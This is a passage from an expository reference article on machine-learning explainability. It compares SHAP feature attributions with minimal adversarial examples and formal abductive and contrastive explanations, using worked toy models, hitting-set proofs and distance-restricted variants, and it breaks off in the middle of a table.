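# Shapley values, minimal adversarial examples and formal explanations: whether they agree on which features matter

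## Three ways to ask which features matter

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input variable, or feature, a number for how much it contributed. Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2022) call the approach extremely popular in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Its best-known form uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The best-known software is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. That paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) repeat in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

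People commonly read a SHAP ranking as showing what the prediction depends on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) supported that reading in an early paper on the method, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, where they wrote that a feature value with a larger contribution has a larger influence on the model's prediction. In one of their cases, a model predicted that a patient's breast cancer would probably not return, and most of the contribution to that prediction came from a low number of positive lymph nodes. They report that oncologists found explanations of this type very useful.

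A doctor who reads such a list might also ask whether a different lymph-node count would have changed the prediction, or whether this count guarantees the prediction whatever the other measurements are. Both questions have exact answers. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's prediction, addresses the first, and research on formal explanations, which rest on logical proof about the model, addresses the second. If the SHAP ranking conflicts with those answers, a reader may give weight to features that have no bearing on the prediction and overlook the ones that determine it. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang warn of this in *Explainability is Not a Game* (2024), especially for medical uses.

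### Classifiers, instances and a small example

A classifier is a function that takes a value for each of *n* features and returns a class, such as "recurs" or "does not recur". The function must not be constant, because there would be nothing to explain if it always returned the same class. An instance is one input together with the classifier's prediction for it. Every explanation discussed here concerns a single instance, and a feature that determines one prediction may be irrelevant to another.

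The following model, constructed for this reference, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 unless x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. It could represent a lender's rule, where x₁ = 1 means the applicant has a steady income, x₂ = 1 means the applicant has debts, and an output of 1 means approval. The rule refuses only applicants who have debts and no steady income. The instance to explain is (1, 1), an applicant with both a steady income and debts, whom the rule approves. All four possible inputs are equally likely.

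### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a solution for cooperative games. A game of this kind consists of a set *N* of *n* players and a characteristic function *v*, which gives every set of players a worth, with the empty set worth 0. The Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

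The square bracket is the worth that player *i* adds by joining the set *S*. The fraction in front is easiest to understand by imagining that the players arrive one at a time in random order. In |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! of the *n*! possible orders, the members of *S* come first, in any order, then player *i*, then everyone else. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the members of *S* are present when player *i* arrives, and the sum is the average worth that player *i* adds on arrival. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining either single player and 1/3 for joining both. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) similarly describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

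The value's appeal comes from its axioms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko list four:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same worth to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: if the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, each player's value is also the sum of the values in those two.

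Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley himself used three, because his first combined efficiency and the dummy axiom.

### From games to SHAP scores

To apply the value to a classifier, one treats the features as players and then has to decide what a set of features is worth. Štrumbelj and Kononenko took the model's expected output when the features in the set keep the instance's values and all the others vary uniformly over their possible values. They subtracted the expected output with nothing fixed, so that the empty set is worth 0. The subtraction has no effect on the scores, because the Shapley formula uses only differences in worth. If *f* is the model and *a* is the input being explained, the characteristic function is, up to that constant,

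$$v(S)=\mathbf{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_i=a_i \text{ for all } i\in S\bigr]$$

A feature's SHAP score is its Shapley value in this game. The score is positive if the feature's value raises the output on average and negative if it lowers the output.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko went through all the sets because earlier methods could miss features that matter. Those methods masked one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. For the expression "1 OR 1", they give both inputs a score of zero, since the result is still 1 when either one is hidden. The Shapley value gives each input 1/8. The two scores add up to 1/4, the gap between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 3/4.

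Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula another way seven years later. They considered all explanations that add up a baseline and one number per feature, and required three properties. The sum must equal the model's output (local accuracy). Absent features must get 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall (consistency). They showed that only Shapley values meet all three. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorem treats the characteristic function as fixed, and that the choice of function matters. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer expected output over some other measure of a set's worth.

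Lundberg and Lee define the expectation as conditional, so fixing one feature also shifts the likely values of any features correlated with it. To make the calculation practical, they also offer an approximation that assumes the features are independent. The two versions give the same result when the inputs are independent and uniform, as in the lending example.

Exact scores take a lot of computation because they require an expected output for every set of features, and a model with 20 features has more than a million sets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore sampled random orders of arrival and random inputs. They calculated that in the worst case about 65,000 samples per feature would put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true scores. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores together with a weighted linear regression. Because the SHAP tool produces estimates, which can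 differ significantly from the exact scores, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) distinguish the two in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. A bad ranking from the tool may be due to the estimate or to the score it estimates, and the only way to find out which is to calculate the exact scores.

The exact calculation for the lending rule takes a few lines. The table gives the expected output for each set of fixed features. The last column, needed later, shows whether the output is certain to be 1.

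| Features fixed at 1 | Inputs still possible | Expected output | Output certain to be 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 | No |
| x₁ | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | Yes |
| x₂ | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/2 | No |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1,1) | 1 | Yes |

The two features can be added in either order. If x₁ is added first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, it lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, and x₁ then raises it by 1/2. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8 and x₂ a score of (−1/4 + 0)/2 = −1/8. The scores sum to 1/4, the difference between this applicant's output and the average, as efficiency requires.

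The negative score for x₂ makes sense as a Shapley value because, when income is unknown, applicants with debts are approved half the time, compared with three quarters of applicants overall.

### What must change: minimal adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that an image classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong label. People could hardly see the difference, yet the network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks.

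Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of an alteration by its Euclidean length. An alteration that is small in this sense can touch every pixel a little, and then it gives no short list of features that matter. The comparison with SHAP scores needs a different measure, the l₀ or Hamming distance, which is simply the number of features whose values differ between two inputs:

$$\|x-a\|_0=\bigl|\{\,i : x_i\neq a_i\,\}\bigr|$$

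This count does not depend on how far a feature moves, so changing income from 30,000 to 30,001 counts the same as changing it to zero.

The choice of distance also takes "adversarial" further from its usual meaning. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to the original, on which the network gives a wrong answer. Huang and Marques-Silva replace the upper limit on the distance with a requirement of minimality, and they need the new prediction only to be different, not wrong.

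An adversarial example is a changed version of the original input that gets a different prediction. It is minimal if changing only some of the features it changes, whatever their new values, would never alter the prediction. A smallest adversarial example changes the fewest features needed to alter the prediction. Every smallest adversarial example is minimal, but a minimal one may not be smallest. Suppose that a prediction changes when feature 1 changes, and also when features 2 and 3 change together, but not when either of those two changes alone. Then {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal sets of changed features, but only {1} is smallest. Someone who looks only for the smallest change would not learn that features 2 and 3 can also alter the prediction.

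In the lending example, only the input (0, 1) leads to refusal. It differs from the instance only in x₁, so it is a minimal adversarial example and also the smallest, at a distance of 1. Changing only x₂ gives (1, 0), which still leads to approval.

### What suffices: abductive and contrastive explanations

Formal explanations begin from the guarantee. A sufficient set is a set of features that, fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features do. In symbols, *S* is sufficient if

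$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i=a_i \text{ for all } i\in S\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(a)$$

The papers call this a "weak abductive explanation". For models that output a number, Létoffé and colleagues replace the equality on the right with the condition that the output changes by at most a chosen tolerance.

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so an abductive explanation is defined as a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. It can be read as a rule that if these features have these values, then the model makes this prediction. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defined the same kind of object and called it a prime-implicant explanation. Later that year, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the idea to any model that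 can be written as constraints for an automated solver, and tried it on neural networks. This second paper appeared at a conference in 2019, which is why accounts of the field date its beginning to 2018 or 2019.

Their procedure for finding an abductive explanation starts with all the features fixed at the instance's values. For each feature in turn, it uses the solver to check whether the other features still fixed guarantee the prediction, and drops the feature if they do. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed while more features were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The procedure makes one solver call per feature, although a single call can be hard for a large network. Finding the smallest abductive explanation is harder and can take exponentially many calls.

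For the lending rule, the procedure starts with {x₁, x₂}. It keeps x₁, because fixing only x₂ = 1 does not guarantee approval: (0, 1) is refused. It then drops x₂, because x₁ = 1 guarantees approval on its own, which leaves {x₁}. The last column of the table shows that the only sufficient sets are {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}. Since x₂ can be dropped from the larger set, {x₁} is the only abductive explanation.

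A prediction can have several abductive explanations, and the order in which the procedure tries the features determines which one it finds. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in which a model takes two integers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either value guarantees the output by itself.

A contrastive explanation is instead a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction while all the others keep the instance's values. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this property. The lending example again has only one, {x₁}. The definition is close to that of a minimal adversarial example, except that an adversarial example is a concrete input with changed feature values rather than a set of features.

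A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. A feature is relevant exactly when some minimal adversarial example changes it, so asking what suffices and asking what must change give the same features. In the lending example, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that an irrelevant feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". Once the features of any abductive explanation are fixed, changing an irrelevant feature cannot change the prediction. They also appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that a rule is worse if it contains a feature it does not need. The guarantee about the prediction is strong, but it holds only while the explanation's features stay fixed. The applicant's debts make no difference while x₁ stays at 1, but they determine the prediction for applicants without a steady income, and the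 SHAP score averages over those applicants too.

The score of −1/8 for x₂ does not break the dummy axiom, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko paraphrase as saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. "No influence" here means that fixing the feature never changes the expected output, whichever features are already fixed. Fixing x₂ when no other feature is fixed lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, so the axiom does not apply to it. A feature is irrelevant, however, if no abductive explanation needs it. A feature can easily be irrelevant without being a dummy, and the axioms then allow it a non-zero score.

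Relevance is also limited because it classes features as relevant or irrelevant without ranking them within either group, and Marques-Silva and Huang themselves describe it as coarse-grained. Marques-Silva helped to develop abductive explanations and co-wrote much of the criticism of SHAP scores that relies on them. This doesn't weaken any proof or calculation, but whether irrelevance is the right meaning of "unimportant" remains open to dispute.

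### Three kinds of agreement

Someone who asks whether SHAP scores agree with the other two approaches may mean any of three claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others.

One claim is that a feature has a SHAP score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when this condition fails, either because an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score or because a relevant feature has a score of 0. The scores in the lending example are misleading by this definition because x₂ is irrelevant but has a score of −1/8. This is much less serious than a score of 0 for x₁ would have been, since few people would misunderstand why the rule approved the applicant.

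Another claim is that the rankings agree. Relevance only sorts features into two groups, so we can only use it to test whether any irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. A finer comparison also needs a graded formal score, and several researchers have constructed such scores. The result also depends on how we rank negative SHAP scores. A relevant feature with a score of −0.5 ranks below an irrelevant one with a score of 0 if we order by signed value, but above it if we order by absolute value. Létoffé and colleagues compute both orders in their experiments. In the lending example, x₁ ranks above x₂ in both orders, so the ranking is correct even though the zeros are not.

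The remaining claim is that the top features agree. This matters most in practice, because someone reading a SHAP chart for a model with dozens of features will probably look at only a few of them. It is also the weakest claim if agreement means only that the top features are relevant. When features are ordered by absolute score, matching zeros guarantee that every relevant feature ranks above every irrelevant one, which in turn guarantees that relevant features are at the top. Neither implication holds in reverse. A model that gives an irrelevant feature a small non-zero score therefore refutes the claim about zeros, but its top features may still all be relevant.

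Beyond relevance, one can ask whether fixing the top features guarantees the prediction or whether changing them can overturn it, and the two answers can differ. Another model constructed for this reference has four features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees the output, but changing both does not alter it, because x₃ and x₄ are still 1. Changing x₁ and x₃ does alter the output, but fixing them does not guarantee it. All four features are relevant, and they all have the same SHAP score because swapping the two pairs, or the features within a pair, leaves the model unchanged. A list of individual scores therefore cannot show which two features would guarantee the prediction and which two could overturn it.

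## Why minimal adversarial examples and formal explanations select the same features

In the model with four features, no pair that guarantees the output can also overturn it, but the pairs that guarantee it cover all four features, and so do the pairs that can overturn it. More generally, for every classifier and every instance, the features that appear in at least one abductive explanation are exactly those that at least one minimal adversarial example changes. The proof first relates minimal adversarial examples to contrastive explanations, then relates contrastive explanations to abductive ones.

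### From adversarial examples to contrastive explanations

For any input *x*, let *D*(*x*) be the set of features whose values differ from those of the instance *a*:

$$D(x)=\{\,i : x_i\neq a_i\,\}$$

The l₀ distance is the size of *D*(*x*), and an adversarial example *x* is minimal if no adversarial example changes only part of *D*(*x*). The claim is that a set *Y* is a contrastive explanation exactly when *Y* = *D*(*x*) for some minimal adversarial example *x*.

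A contrastive explanation *Y* is a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction. So some adversarial example *x* differs from *a* only within *Y*. It must differ on all of *Y*, because otherwise a smaller set of features would be enough to alter the prediction. Hence *D*(*x*) = *Y*. For the same reason, no adversarial example changes only a proper subset of *Y*, so *x* is minimal.

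Now let *x* be a minimal adversarial example. Changing the features in *D*(*x*) can alter the prediction, because *x* does so. If changing only a proper subset of *D*(*x*) could also alter it, some adversarial example would change only the features in that subset, and *x* would not be minimal. So *D*(*x*) is a contrastive explanation.

Several minimal adversarial examples can share one contrastive explanation. For instance, x₁ in the lending rule could be an amount of income, with the lender refusing indebted applicants who earned less than 20,000. Each income below 20,000 would then give a different adversarial example, but the set of changed features would always be {x₁}.

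*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a similar result in terms of size. It states that a set of features can alter the prediction if and only if there is an adversarial example whose l₀ distance equals the size of the set. Read literally, this is not quite right, because the lending rule has an adversarial example at distance 1, but {x₂}, which also has size 1, cannot alter the approval. The proof works with the changed features themselves, so it supports the statement about sets.

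### Hitting sets

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of the sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

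A set *S* of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If *S* contains no feature from some contrastive explanation *Y*, then changing the features in *Y* can change the prediction while *S* stays fixed, so *S* is not sufficient. Conversely, if *S* is not sufficient, some adversarial example changes no feature in *S*. The features it does change include a contrastive explanation, so *S* contains no feature from that explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets.

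Similarly, changing a set of features can alter the prediction exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every abductive explanation. If it includes none from some abductive explanation, those features stay fixed and guarantee the prediction. In the four-feature model, the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. The four contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that include a feature from each, namely {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}.

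The theorem comes from *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987), which is about inferring which parts of a device are broken from a description of how it should behave and an observation that conflicts with the description. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

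One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. The minimal conflict sets of gates are {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}. These give three diagnoses: X₁ is broken, X₂ and A₂ are both broken, or X₂ and O₁ are both broken.

To apply this to a classifier, we replace "the component works" with "the feature keeps the instance's value" and take the observation to be that the prediction has changed. The features of an abductive explanation cannot all keep their values if the prediction changes, so they form a minimal conflict set. A contrastive explanation is a diagnosis. The proof by Ignatiev and colleagues consists of this translation and an appeal to Reiter's theorem. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's algorithm for listing diagnoses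 could miss some, and published a corrected version. The error did not affect the theorem.

### An earlier result about whole models

A year before the theorem about single instances, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) connected the two for a whole model. It defined an absolute explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees that prediction for every input with those values, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. The paper proved that every explanation and every counterexample give different values to at least one feature, because otherwise some input could match both and the model would have to give it two predictions.

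For the lending rule, approval has two absolute explanations, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and one counterexample, x₁ = 0 together with x₂ = 1. The adversarial example nearest to an instance combines the nearest counterexample with the instance's own values for all other features, which here gives (0, 1).

The counterexample includes x₂, although x₂ is irrelevant for the applicant at (1, 1). This applicant already has debts, so only the income has to change. The 2019 theorem therefore does not directly show which features are relevant to one prediction. That requires the version for single instances.

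The 2019 paper also reports a test on neural networks trained to tell handwritten 5s from 6s. The researchers used black-and-white images and let only the pixels in a small patch vary. For a picture of a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. The prediction stays at 5 as long as any one of those pixels is black, and changes to 6 only when all 20 are white. A picture of a 6 with a patch of seven pixels gave the same pattern with the colours reversed.

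### Relevant features are those that minimal adversarial examples change

Suppose that feature *i* is in an abductive explanation *X*. Without *i*, the rest of *X* no longer guarantees the prediction, so it shares no feature with some contrastive explanation *Y*. But *X* does share a feature with *Y*, and that feature must be *i*. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation swapped. A feature is therefore in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation, and so exactly when some minimal adversarial example changes it.

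Huang and Marques-Silva state this equivalence without proof in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They also state that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, there is another one that leaves this feature alone and changes only some of the others. This also follows, because the set of features changed by the first example contains a contrastive explanation, and every feature in a contrastive explanation is relevant. However, the second example may have to give those features different values than the first does.

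The equivalence holds only for minimal adversarial examples. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's models has three binary features and predicts class 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it predicts class 3 if x₃ = 1, class 2 if only x₂ = 1, and class 0 if x₂ and x₃ are both 0. For the instance (1, 0, 0), every input with x₁ = 0 is an adversarial example, including (0, 1, 1), which changes all three features. Only (0, 0, 0) is minimal, and it changes only x₁, the one relevant feature.

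The relevant features can also differ between two inputs to the same model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a model that outputs x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. For (1, 0, 1), the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. The minimal adversarial examples for this second input are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and neither changes x₃.

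Huang and Marques-Silva present the link with adversarial examples as further support for their case against SHAP scores. Because both criteria always select the same features, a non-zero SHAP score for an irrelevant feature conflicts with both at once, so the link is not a second, independent finding. The theorem does give another reason to accept the criterion based on formal explanations. A reader who is not persuaded by Occam's razor may still agree that a feature is unimportant if no minimal way of changing the prediction involves it. But someone who thinks importance means average effect has no more reason to accept the adversarial criterion than the formal one.

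### Minimal and smallest

The two agree when all the minimal adversarial examples are used, but the smallest ones alone may miss some of the features. Another model constructed for this reference has three binary features and outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. A hitting set must contain x₁ and one of the other two, so the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

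All three features are relevant, but the smallest adversarial example, (0, 1, 1), changes only x₁. Fixing x₁ alone does not guarantee the output, so every abductive explanation also needs x₂ or x₃. A smallest adversarial example changes only relevant features, but it may not change all of them.

A smallest adversarial example changes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every abductive explanation. In particular, as Ignatiev and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, a single feature is a contrastive explanation exactly when it occurs in every abductive explanation. In the model with three features, x₁ is the only such feature.

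The same relation helps find the smallest abductive explanation, which is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining neural networks, calls this a "minimum" explanation to distinguish it from a minimal one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that finding such a set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern optimisation software can often find one in practice, and this route is often faster than searching for the explanation directly.

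One abductive explanation establishes that its own features are relevant, but it leaves the status of the others open. One way to settle them is to list all the explanations, and the 2019 paper contains an algorithm that uses hitting sets to do this for absolute explanations. The same loop works for a single instance. In the model with three features, it could run as follows:

1. Test whether the prediction is guaranteed with nothing fixed. It is not, and the solver might return (1, 0, 0), which gives the contrastive explanation {x₂, x₃}.
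2. Choose a smallest set that meets {x₂, x₃}, such as {x₂}, and test it. Fixing x₂ is not sufficient, because (0, 1, 1) changes the prediction, which gives the contrastive explanation {x₁}.
3. Choose a smallest set that meets both, such as {x₁, x₂}. It is sufficient, so record it as an abductive explanation.
4. Test the only other minimal set that meets both, {x₁, x₃}. It is also sufficient, and the search is complete.

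A single prediction from a trained model can have many explanations. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and contrastive explanation for every instance they used from six datasets. The models were sets of decision trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three. On the Lending dataset, an instance had on average 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations. On the German dataset, it had 59.2 and 66.8, so any single explanation there is only a small part of the full set. Listing them all took less than three seconds per instance on average for five of the datasets and about 17 seconds for German. Contrastive explanations were usually smaller than abductive ones, and many had only one feature.

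Relevant features are easier to find when the model is a single decision tree. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), one can compute all the contrastive explanations of a prediction in polynomial time when the features are binary, but this is not true of the abductive explanations. The contrastive explanations are enough to identify every relevant feature because, taken together, they contain the same features as the abductive ones.

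### Where the equivalence stops

The proofs count any different prediction as a success. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the duality no longer applies if the prediction must change to one particular class, as in the attacks that made a classifier label pictures "ostrich". In Huang and Marques-Silva's model with four classes, for example, x₁ is the only relevant feature for the instance (1, 0, 0). But reaching class 3 requires setting x₁ to 0 and x₃ to 1, so even the smallest change that reaches this class involves x₃, an irrelevant feature.

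The equivalence can also fail under a different distance. Huang and Marques-Silva restrict their results on adversarial examples to features that are not real-valued. The l₀ proof does not need this restriction, because it uses only which features differ, not by how much. The restriction matters when "nearest" has its ordinary meaning, as another example constructed for this reference shows.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, can each take any real value from 0 to 10, and the instance is (0, 0). The class changes if x₁ is at least 10, or if both features are at least 1. Raising x₁ to 10 changes the class on its own, but no change to x₂ alone does. The only contrastive explanation is {x₁}, so the only abductive explanation is also {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant. Yet the nearest adversarial example in Euclidean distance is (1, 1), which changes both features. Its distance is √2, or about 1.4, compared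 with 10 for (10, 0).

This does not contradict the theorem, because (1, 1) is not minimal in the l₀ sense. Changing x₁ alone can also change the prediction, but x₁ has to move ten times as far. Most work on adversarial examples is about small changes, and by that standard x₂ matters a great deal here. An ordinary adversarial attack can therefore select a feature that the formal definition classes as irrelevant, so a SHAP ranking that disagrees with such an attack may still agree with the abductive explanations.

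### Explanations within a distance

The formal definitions can take distance into account if they ignore inputs that are too far away. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) described "localized" explanations that consider only inputs within a certain Hamming distance, and noted that other distances would also work. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, developed the idea for the whole family of l_p distances, which includes the Euclidean distance (*p* = 2) and the largest change in any single feature (*p* = ∞). A set *S* is sufficient within distance ε if

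$$\forall x:\ \bigl(x_i=a_i \text{ for all } i\in S\ \text{ and }\ \|x-a\|_p\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(a)$$

A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction within a permitted distance ε. A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, when allowed to vary, can change the prediction within that distance. The original definitions are the special case in which the distance is l₀ and ε equals the number of features.

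Huang and Marques-Silva proved that hitting-set duality still holds. The argument above also carries over unchanged, because it never depends on which inputs are possible, as long as both kinds of explanation use the same ones. The relevant features do change with the distance, as the example with two real features shows:

| Limit on Euclidean distance | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations | Relevant features |
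|---|---|---|---|
| Less than √2 | None | The empty set | None |
| From √2 to just under 10 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} | x₁ and x₂ |
| 10 or more | {x₁} | {x₁} | x₁ |

When the distance limit is below √2, there are no adversarial examples, so the prediction is guaranteed even with no features fixed. At a limit of 2, the input (10, 0) is out of reach, and the prediction can change only if both features change. Fixing either one at 0 prevents that, so x₂ is relevant. At a limit of 10, x₂ becomes irrelevant again.

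The table conflicts with a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the distance grows. Here it falls from two to one. It also falls in an example from their own paper, where one contrastive explanation with two features splits into two with one feature each, so two abductive explanations become one. However, a set of features that is sufficient within one distance is also sufficient within any shorter distance.

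Anyone who calls a feature irrelevant must therefore specify the range of inputs, and the definitions do not determine the right range. Huang and Marques-Silva write that in practice the choice of ε depends on how much the explanation should cover, or on how much robustness one wants. An unrestricted explanation avoids the choice, but it ignores how far a feature's value has to move to change the prediction.

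### Computing explanations with a robustness checker

Robustness checkers are programs that either find an adversarial example within a given distance or prove that there is none. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such a program can compute a distance-restricted abductive explanation if it lets the user hold chosen features fixed, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and finds one whenever one exists.

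The method uses the earlier procedure for dropping features, but with the checker instead of the solver. The program releases the features one at a time, and fixes a feature again if the checker then finds an adversarial example within the distance.

In the example with two real features and a limit of 2, suppose the program releases x₁ first. With x₂ held at 0, the checker finds no adversarial example, so x₁ stays free. When the program releases x₂ as well, the checker finds (1, 1), so x₂ must stay fixed and the explanation is {x₂}. If the program releases x₂ first, the explanation is {x₁}. To find a contrastive explanation, the program starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if an adversarial example still exists.

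A second algorithm works on groups of features and can need fewer than one query per feature when the explanation is small. If the checker runs out of time on a query, the program keeps that feature fixed, so the resulting set still guarantees the prediction within the distance but may contain unnecessary features.

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the method on 45 neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has five input features and 300 ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. They used three random inputs per network, distances of 0.05 and 0.1, and a checker called Marabou. Earlier methods for unrestricted explanations had worked on networks with only about 20 units. The new method handles larger networks, but its explanations cover only a small region around each input, and each explanation took only five queries because there were only five features.

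*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes distance-restricted explanations as giving up validity for all inputs to handle larger models. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) added algorithms for finding the smallest distance-restricted contrastive explanations and for listing both abductive and contrastive ones. These lists can also be used to compute importance scores. The restricted version has become so common that *FAME* uses "abductive explanation" and "distance-restricted explanation" as synonyms. However, a feature that is irrelevant within the distance limit may still be relevant when all inputs are considered.

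Optimal explanations are hard to compute for large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers can compute them for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On networks with about 230,000 units, a checker limited to 60 seconds per query found no counterexamples in several hours of computation per image. The paper therefore aims for "verifier-optimal" explanations, which are optimal only relative to what the checker can establish. These are a weaker standard for comparison with SHAP scores, since a feature that stays in the set only because the checker ran out of time has not been shown to be relevant.

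## Constructed models in which the answers disagree

Formal explanations and minimal adversarial examples always select the same features, so a single small model can put SHAP scores in conflict with both. The conflict is mild in the lending rule, where the irrelevant feature has a non-zero score but the ranking is still right. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang constructed a decision tree for which the ranking is also wrong. The only feature that can keep or change the prediction has a SHAP score of zero, while two irrelevant features have non-zero scores.

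### A tree whose only relevant feature scores zero

The tree has three features. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, are 0 or 1, and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 4 at (0, 0, 1), 7 at (0, 1, 1) and 0 at the other four inputs. All twelve inputs are equally likely, and the instance is (1, 1, 2), where the output is 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a college that uses the tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The first feature is 1 for honours students, the second is 1 for students from urban households, and the third gives the field of study: humanities, arts or sciences. The instance is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four or seven if they study arts and none otherwise.

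Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1. Changing x₁ to 0 always alters the output, which becomes 0, 4 or 7. The set {x₁} is therefore the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation, and (0, 1, 2) is the only minimal adversarial example. Features x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant.

To calculate the SHAP scores, we need the expected output for each set of fixed features. It is 1 for every set that contains x₁. The other four sets give the following values.

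| Features fixed | Outputs to average | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six 1s, four 0s, 4 and 7 | 17/12 |
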